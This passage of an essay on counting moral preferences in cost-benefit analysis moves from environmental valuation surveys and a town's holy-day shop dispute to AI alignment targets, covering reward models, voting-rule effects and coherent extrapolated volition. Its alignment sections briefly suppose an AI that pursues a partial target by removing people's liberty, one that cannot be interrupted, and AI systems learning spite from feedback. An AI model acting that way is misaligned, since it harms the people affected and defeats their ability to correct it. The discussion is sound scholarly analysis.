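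The economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman (not the Hausman who writes about preferences as states of mind) concluded in 1994 that the surveys don't measure preferences about the environment. One way to check is an adding-up test. Researchers ask one group what they would pay to protect two lakes, and a second group what they would pay to protect only the first. They ask a third group about the second lake, after telling them that their household has already paid to protect the first. If people have consistent preferences, the last two answers should add up to the first. But if people would pay $50 to feel they had helped, all three answers will be about $50, and the two lakes will be valued at $50 if researchers ask about them together and $100 if they ask separately. Diamond and Hausman thought that courts and agencies should not use such numbers, and denied that some number is better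 than none.

Defenders of the method replied that bad surveys don't discredit good ones. In 1993 a government panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded that careful surveys could give courts a starting point for assessing damages. It recommended interviews in person, a yes-or-no vote on a specific tax, and reminders of what else people could do with their money. The bird study met neither of the first two conditions, since the researchers recruited people in shopping malls and let them name any amount. Michael Hanemann, who had worked on the Alaska survey, noted that the researchers had also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so people could reasonably have thought that all three losses were small. Carson later collected many studies in which people were willing to pay more for larger benefits.

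These replies explain the bird study fairly well, but even if people will pay more for a larger benefit, they may not pay enough more. Posner and Sunstein describe a version of this problem that good interviewing doesn't fix. Suppose a survey finds that the average American would pay $5 a year to protect fish in the Atlantic, which comes to over $1 billion. A thousand surveys about a thousand other worthy regulations might each get the same answer, but few people would pay $5,000 a year for all of them. The Alaska survey is good evidence that many households would have voted for those escort ships at that price, but much weaker evidence of what they would have paid if they had also been considering the other 999 causes.

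Donations are one alternative, since they involve real money. Americans give about 2% of national income to charity, so any single cause gets very little. Posner and Sunstein think donations may understate what people would pay, because some would give only if they knew that others would too.

### Citizens and consumers

The philosopher Mark Sagoff thinks better surveys wouldn't help, because the questions are the wrong sort. In his view, people who say what they would pay to protect whales are usually answering as citizens, saying what they think the community ought to do. Economists then treat them as consumers, as if paying to save whales were the same as paying for a pleasant feeling about whales.

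Sagoff thinks this leaves economists with a dilemma. If they include moral commitments in the sum, it no longer measures welfare, because people don't hold these commitments for their own benefit. If they exclude them, they ignore the terms in which people argue about public policy. He suspects that economists invented existence value so they could count moral commitments and still call the sum a measure of welfare.

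The economist Raymond Kopp, another member of the Alaska team, replied that people have preferences about what kind of society they live in as well as about coffee and tea, and that acting on their ethics makes them better off. He also observed that people trade their ethics against other things. He gives to charity because he thinks he should, but gives less in hard times, when he needs the money for his children.

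Kopp's second point is better than his first. The first commits him to saying that Richard Dudgeon, the George Bernard Shaw character who is willing to hang in another man's place, acts for his own benefit. Overvold's objection applies, since this makes self-sacrifice impossible. But Sagoff's argument shows only that a sum containing commitments isn't a measure of welfare. The sum could still be useful for finding out what people would agree to pay for. It doesn't show whether they are right, and a survey respondent who thinks that whaling is wrong probably wants the government to consider the reasons as well as the $31.

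### Who would count what

Posner and Sunstein think agencies should count moral commitments because people lose welfare when others violate them. They imagine Sam, who gives $1,000 a year to a charity that protects dolphins from fishing nets and feels a pang of unhappiness whenever he hears that dolphins have died. His unhappiness is a loss in addition to the dolphins' own, so an agency that leaves it out undercounts the losses. They don't think Sam's $1,000 shows what the dolphins are worth, since dolphins would matter even if nobody cared about them. They also wouldn't count what someone would pay on principle if that person would feel no loss.

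That exception brings them close to a view Posner had defended earlier with Matthew Adler. In *Rethinking Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Adler and Posner deny that governments should satisfy unrestricted preferences, and defend cost-benefit analysis as a reasonable way to promote welfare. They would exclude disinterested preferences, the ones people hold for reasons other than their own good.

Measuring only the part that counts is difficult. If we asked the seventy objectors what they would pay, they would say £20 each, half of it for disapproval they don't feel as a loss. Posner and Sunstein would count only the other £10, which would make opening the shops worth 750 − 700 = +£50. The survey would give 750 − 1,400 = −£650. Posner and Sunstein suspect that people normally feel a loss when others violate their commitments, and that willingness to pay is usually a good guide to that loss. That may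 be true of Sam, but in the town, using willingness to pay would double the objectors' measured loss.

The economist Richard Zerbe avoids this difficulty by counting moral sentiments whenever people would pay for them, whether or not those people feel anything. In 2006, he and two colleagues proposed adding these sentiments to the standard test. This makes sense if the purpose is to find projects that people would willingly fund together, such as the ninety taxpayers' gift to the poor. Zerbe relies on the law to limit what counts. For example, a thief's gain from stolen goods doesn't count, because the thief has no right to them.

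Kaplow and Shavell also count everything people care about, but they count a concern for fairness only as a taste. Hoffman and O'Shea (2002) write in *Can Law and Economics Be Both Practical and Principled?* that Kaplow and Shavell think moral beliefs about the law should affect policy in the same way as a taste for "art, nature, or fine wine". On this view, if an unfair law upsets people, only their distress counts against it.

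Hoffman and O'Shea point out that if analysts count every preference, cost-benefit analysis might itself fail a cost-benefit test. Psychological studies suggest that people sometimes prefer that courts and officials not decide things on economic grounds, and this preference would have to be counted too. Kaplow and Shavell consider letting officials present their decisions in a "language of fairness" instead, but this would give up the openness that Posner and Sunstein regard as one of the method's main virtues.

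Posner and Sunstein acknowledge that their proposal could admit many moral preferences, including those of people who would pay to ban contraceptives, same-sex marriage or Sunday trading. Their first limit is that agencies may ignore any commitment that conflicts with the Constitution or a statute, so a preference for racial segregation counts for nothing, however much its supporters would pay. They add that liberals can accept their argument only for cases that involve harm to others, such as prison rape or climate change.

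Neither limit follows from a concern for welfare. The first wouldn't exclude the town's objectors, since the Supreme Court has upheld Sunday closing laws. The second would exclude them, but it is Mill's principle, and anyone who adopts it has already decided that some people's distress doesn't count.

### Kidneys

The judge and legal scholar Guido Calabresi thinks economists should also count the distress people feel when others sell things like organs. Posner and Sunstein hesitate, because the same argument could threaten freedom of contract in many other settings. The weight of the argument would depend partly on whether people's objections are absolute or give way when enough is at stake.

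Julio Elías, Nicola Lacetera and Mario Macis tested this in *Paying for Kidneys?* (2019), a survey experiment with 2,666 Americans. US law forbids paying kidney donors, and many patients die waiting for a transplant. Participants compared the present system with systems that would pay donors, which varied in who would pay and how many more transplants would result. About 20% would switch to supporting payment if it produced enough extra transplants. Many others supported or opposed payment regardless of the number. Participants particularly disliked having patients pay donors directly, which they thought unfair.

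About a fifth of these people, then, would accept what they find repugnant if it saved enough lives. A method that weighs repugnance against other things describes them well but describes the firm opponents badly. Those opponents may refuse any trade, or they may have wanted more transplants than the experiment offered. A survey about money would also have trouble with them, because people who reject the question tend to answer zero or name an enormous sum, and researchers often discard such answers as protests. Knowing that people dislike direct payment is more useful to a legislator than any total, since a public agency could pay the donors instead.

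### The rules now in force

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the main US guidance, Circular A-4, in 2003. The Biden administration replaced it in November 2023 with a longer version that let agencies weight costs and benefits by income. In January 2025, the White House (2025) ordered OMB to revoke the new version and restore the old one, and OMB did so in February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In April, OMB director Russell Vought also restored the 1992 text of the companion guidance on federal spending (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

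The analysis is still required. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, November 2026) quotes two analysts who want an exemption for tax and benefit rules, where they think the analysis gives little useful guidance.

Under the 2003 circular, agencies should measure benefits by willingness to pay, preferably as shown by what people do. Surveys are the fallback, and the Bureau of Land Management's *Guidance on the Use of Stated Preference Methods* (2013) reprints the passage that allows them for non-use values. The circular includes a warning that surveys should look beyond a "warm glow", the same concern that Kahneman and Knetsch raised. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) lists surveys in its guidelines as the only commonly used method for non-use values.

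Agencies don't have to put a monetary value on people's general concern for others' welfare, because it adds to both benefits and costs, as Ben's concern for Ann did. If people care about some effects and not others, the agency has to consider that concern when estimating both benefits and costs.

In practice, agencies have only occasionally put a dollar value on moral concern. For a regulation on prison rape, officials used a survey in which Americans outside prison said they would pay over $300,000 to prevent one case. For a regulation on access for wheelchair users, officials calculated how much the average American without a disability would have to be willing to pay for the benefits to exceed the costs, and found that the amount was very small. The circular recommends this kind of calculation when an agency can't put a figure on something important.

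The town council could do the same with disapproval that causes no distress. Once it has priced the shopping, the noise and the distress, opening the shops has a net benefit of £50. Counting the disapproval at 72p per objector would reverse that result, so the council would still have to decide whether to count it.

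## What should an optimising procedure be told to maximise?

Suppose the council gives up arguing about the holy day and hands the decision to a procedure that works out a total for each option and picks the highest. Someone still has to tell the procedure what to add up. For the same hundred residents, the total for opening the shops ranges from −65 to +40:

| What the procedure adds up | Total for opening | What it needs to know | Who judges what to leave out |
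|---|---|---|---|
| All actual preferences | −65 | How strongly each resident wants each outcome | Nobody, because everything counts |
| Informed preferences | −12.5 | What each resident would want if they knew the facts | Whoever says what the facts are, including facts about God |
| Effects on welfare | +5 | Which outcomes make a resident's own life go better or worse | Whoever chooses the theory of welfare |
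| Personal preferences only | +40 | Why each resident wants the shops open or shut | Whoever sorts the motives |

The second total is based on the assumption that half the objectors are misinformed. All four rules need everyone's preferences on a common scale, so Robbins's objection applies to all of them. The first rule needs nothing more, but the other three also require knowledge that votes and prices don't reveal, and they require somebody to judge other people's reasons.

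The shops open under both of the last two rules in the table, so a council that is sure it should ignore unfelt disapproval doesn't have to decide whether the distress is personal.

An official can apply any of these rules within limits set by fixed rights. If residents have a right to trade, the shops may open even if the sum is −65, and the official uses the sum only for remaining questions, such as whether stalls may stand in the main square. If residents have a right to a common day of rest, the shops stay shut even if the sum is +40. The official can apply either right without knowing anyone's motives, but whoever drafted it has already decided whether the shops may open.

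Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe a more flexible constraint, under which the procedure maximises total welfare but limits how much any person or group may lose. With a limit of 100 units, 2,000 mildly prejudiced neighbours could no longer outweigh a persecuted man who loses 1,000. The holy-day decision would still depend on total welfare, because nobody in the town stands to lose more than 2.5 units. But if offence counts as a loss, a single resident who would lose 101 units at the sight of an open shop could keep every shop shut.

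### Searching harder for the wrong thing

A council with two options can do only limited damage. If it opens the shops when the disapproval should have counted, the result is 65 units worse than the alternative. A procedure that could rewrite every by-law might do much more damage while maximising the same target.

Suppose each of the thirty traders would gain 0.1 units from the slight convenience of storing stock in a disused chapel. The objectors never go there and wouldn't feel any distress, but each would disapprove by 3 units. A procedure that ignores disapproval scores this change as a gain of 3. If disapproval should count, the change is a loss of 207. The procedure would go on to find other changes like this, because its target gives no weight to the objectors' disapproval.

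The opposite mistake, counting preferences that should be excluded, also gets worse with more options. Suppose ten residents eat something that the other ninety find mildly disgusting. A ban would take 4 units of utility from each of the ten and give half a unit to each of the ninety, so a procedure that counts every preference scores it at 45 − 40 = +5. The procedure could then select similar bans on clothes and books. If the disgust shouldn't have counted, each such ban is a loss of 40 units.

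Even errors that average out to zero cause trouble when a procedure searches through many options. Suppose 1,000 possible by-laws would all leave the town as well off as it is now, and the procedure's estimates of their value have random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 units. The estimate for a by-law picked at random will be correct on average, but the highest estimate will on average be about 32 units too high.

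Yudkowsky's early essay on what a very powerful AI should aim at, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), makes a similar point about leaving things out. People care about hundreds of things, he argued, so an AI that faithfully pursued ten of them would ignore the rest. It might keep everyone from harm by taking away their liberty. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that if we can't interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure its purpose is the one "which we really desire". The town can at least repeal a by-law, so a council that is unsure of its target has good reason to avoid changes it can't reverse.

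### Rewarding offence

The procedure also changes what people have reason to feel and say. If it maximises welfare, an extra 0.1 units of distress from each objector is enough to close the shops. Objectors could exaggerate their distress, which a good enough hedonimeter would detect. But they could also make themselves more distressed, by dwelling on the thought of open shops and encouraging one another to find it unbearable, and the hedonimeter would then be measuring real distress.

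Objectors who cultivate offence also escape the distress if the procedure closes the shops, because they feel it only when the shops open. If the shops open anyway, the extra distress is a pure loss. The traders could respond by learning to feel more deprived when the shops are shut, and everyone would end up more upset than before.

Filtering preferences changes these incentives but doesn't remove them. If only personal preferences count, objectors have an incentive to complain about the noise. If informed preferences count, objectors who admit they were wrong about the shop assistants lose influence, so they have a reason not to listen.

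Economists call a method strategyproof if nobody can do better by misreporting what they want. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that holding a separate vote for or against on each question is strategyproof if each person's utility is a weighted sum of an outcome's features. Exaggerating achieves nothing, because a furious objector has the same vote as a mildly annoyed one. Another strategyproof method is to pick one resident at random and do what that person wants, which would give the shops a 30% chance of opening. Both methods discard all information about how much people care, and neither stops the objectors from recruiting neighbours who didn't mind before.

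A utilitarian can therefore leave offence out of the sum without appealing to equality or rights, because a rule that rewards offence will tend to produce more of it. But the town then ignores some distress that nobody cultivated. People can also learn to mind noise, but a council can measure decibels and apply a standard figure to every household, while it has no such outside check on offence.

### Moral objections as votes or as evidence

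If Sagoff is right about moral commitments, the council shouldn't weigh the objections against other people's benefits. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, separates several tasks that involve combining preferences. One is interest aggregation, which works out which option is better for people overall and, in Adler's view, should use only preferences that are rational, well informed and self-interested. Another is group decision-making by a voting rule, where voters may follow their interests, their consciences or anything else.

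Adler's own subject is how to aggregate moral preferences. Some philosophers think that moral facts consist in what a group of idealised advisors would prefer, and Adler asks what the facts would be if those advisors disagreed. The advisors' preferences have to be impartial, whereas the preferences that determine a person's welfare have to be self-interested. The objectors' disapproval is not self-interested but might be impartial, so on this view it belongs in a different calculation from the noise.

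Adler shows that if the advisors can disagree in any way about three or more options, a few modest conditions leave only one possible rule for that calculation. These include counting all advisors equally and comparing two options only by how the advisors rank those two. Under this "Unanimity Rule", an option is at least as good as another only if every advisor ranks it at least as high. If one informed and impartial advisor thinks the shops should open and another thinks they should stay shut, neither option is morally better, however many advisors are on each side.

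A council could be less strict and treat the objections as evidence. Seventy people who have each thought hard about the holy day might have noticed something the council missed. If they all took their opinion from one preacher, their objections are closer to one piece of evidence than to seventy. Stronger disgust doesn't make anyone better informed, so the objectors would gain nothing by cultivating it. But this approach is useful only to a council that thinks it might be maximising the wrong thing, because a council that is certain only welfare matters has already decided that the objectors are wrong about what makes trading wrong.

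If the council treats the objections as votes instead, the shops stay shut by 70 votes to 30, and nobody has to investigate motives. The thirty would then need rights to protect them from the majority. The council should also keep unfelt disapproval out of any figures it publishes before the vote, or the same objection will influence the result twice. It could sensibly estimate the effects on trade, noise and rest, publish them, and let residents debate everything else. That takes moral objections more seriously than assigning them a value does, because somebody has to answer them.

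### What AI developers tell their systems to maximise

Companies that train language models have to make a similar choice. In a standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers to the same question and say which is better. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a single score. They then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

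Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain how this works. The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, it is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The method treats disagreement between raters as random error around a shared opinion. When raters really disagree, the gap between two scores reflects how many preferred each answer but not how strongly, because a choice is recorded the same way however much the rater cares.

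Suppose 100 raters compare three answers to whether shops should open on a holy day: "yes", "no", and one that sets out both sides. Fifty-five prefer "yes", then "both sides", then "no". The other forty-five prefer "both sides", then "no", then "yes".

| Answer | Raters who prefer it to each alternative | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 55% over "both sides", 55% over "no" | 55% |
| Both sides | 45% over "yes", 100% over "no" | 72.5% |
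| No | 45% over "yes", 0% over "both sides" | 22.5% |

With enough data, a reward model that can give each answer whatever score fits best ranks the answers by this average. This voting method is called the Borda count, and here "both sides" wins, although a majority prefers "yes". If "no" had not been on the list, "yes" would have won, even though every rater thinks "no" is worse than "both sides". Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that the Borda count favours bland answers over divisive ones.

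Many developers first replace the raters' split verdicts with the majority verdict. "Yes" then beats both alternatives and ranks first, so a step that looks like tidying the data reverses the result. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) points out that developers can end up using a particular voting rule even when they mean to stay neutral.

The next stage of training can magnify small differences in score. Under idealised conditions, it multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the developers push for high scores, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If one answer scores 0.1 more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 1.1 when β is 1 and about 148 when β is 50.

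It is also unclear what kind of preference the scores represent. A rater might choose the answer they would find useful, the one they would want other people to read, or the one that best fits the company's instructions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories, but might answer differently if asked whether such a model would be a good thing overall. When companies ask raters which answer is less harmful, the judgements they get needn't match what anyone wants for themselves. A devout rater could mark down every answer that helps a shop open on a holy day, and the reward model could not distinguish this external preference from a dislike of bad writing.

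More ratings won't fix this. Rodemann and colleagues note that many biases in this kind of data, such as unrepresentative samples, don't shrink as the data grow. Developers also train models on written principles, but people have to choose the principles and resolve conflicts between them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on the subject, finds that most researchers don't define values and use preferences as a stand-in.

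### Removing malice

The computer scientist Stuart Russell would keep preferences as the target. He proposes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from what people do. But his slides for a meeting of the Future of Life Institute (2019) recommend that machines "zero out" preferences that come from sadism, pride or envy.

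In the earlier example, four people who hate Jacob reduced the weight of his welfare in the sum to zero. Russell's exception would restore it to 1. Sarah's welfare would still have a weight of 2, because Russell removes ill will but keeps affection.

As with Harsanyi's rule against malice, most of the objectors' disapproval would stay in the sum, so the shops would stay shut. A machine would also have to tell envy from a justified complaint from people's behaviour alone. Russell's second principle is a good safeguard against misjudging how much the objectors mind, but the machine could not learn by watching them whether their disapproval ought to count.

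There are practical reasons to remove ill will anyway. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, AI systems could learn spite from human preferences, and filtering the feedback used to train them might prevent this with little effort. Filtering could also make the systems easier to exploit, though the researchers doubt that this risk outweighs the benefit.

### What humanity would want

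Yudkowsky's answer was a demanding version of informed preferences. He proposed that a very powerful AI should carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, as far as their wishes then agreed. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it's because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve isn't part of Fred's volition.

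This method filters Fred's preferences by his own ideals rather than an official's judgment, which is an advantage. But some objectors may wish to be more devout, and extrapolating that wish would strengthen their disapproval.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to require more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to prevent something they would regret. He refused to build in any rights, because he expected that if he wrote down ten, he would get at least three wrong. When a correspondent worried that 80% of humanity might then vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, Yudkowsky agreed that this was a real possibility. He would allow at most a "Last Judge", who could look at the outcome and switch the AI off but couldn't change the outcome.

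Yudkowsky's humility about rights is reasonable, but leaving them out also favours any majority whose extrapolated wishes turn out to be cruel. He admitted that the programmers also have to choose how to extrapolate and whom to include. His later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends the idea only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target. For anyone less confident, a simpler target is presumably safer.

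### Agreeing on standards instead

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong target. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are useful evidence of what matters to people but should not themselves be maximised. An AI system should instead follow standards that suit its role and are negotiated by the people it affects. An assistant would respect its user's values but refuse to harm others on the user's behalf. For some purposes, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let a minority block what most people want. Copyright holders, for example, might have a veto over the copying of their work.

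Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) add in *Full-Stack Alignment* that nobody can launder preferences using preferences alone. Someone has to decide what counts as full information, or which choices to ignore because the person was addicted, and those decisions depend on values from outside the preference ranking. Every filter in the town's table depends on such values. They favour instead giving AI systems structured descriptions of people's values and the reasons behind them, but concede that this is still mostly theoretical.

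One worry about negotiated standards is that people won't agree on them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that it is easier to agree on rules for a particular system than on a single scale for ranking every outcome, and that systems could follow the rules people would have agreed to had they negotiated. The first reply is persuasive for systems such as self-driving cars, since people who disagree about religion can still agree that cars should stop at red lights. The second reply brings back the problem with informed preferences, because whoever models the imaginary negotiation has to decide what a devout objector would accept.

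They also suggest that people who can't agree could each use their own AI system, as long as it does little harm to anyone else. A trader and an objector could then have assistants with quite different values. But the objectors think an open shop harms them, or at least their town, and the traders deny it. The two sides would have to settle that dispute before they could agree on which harms their assistants should avoid.
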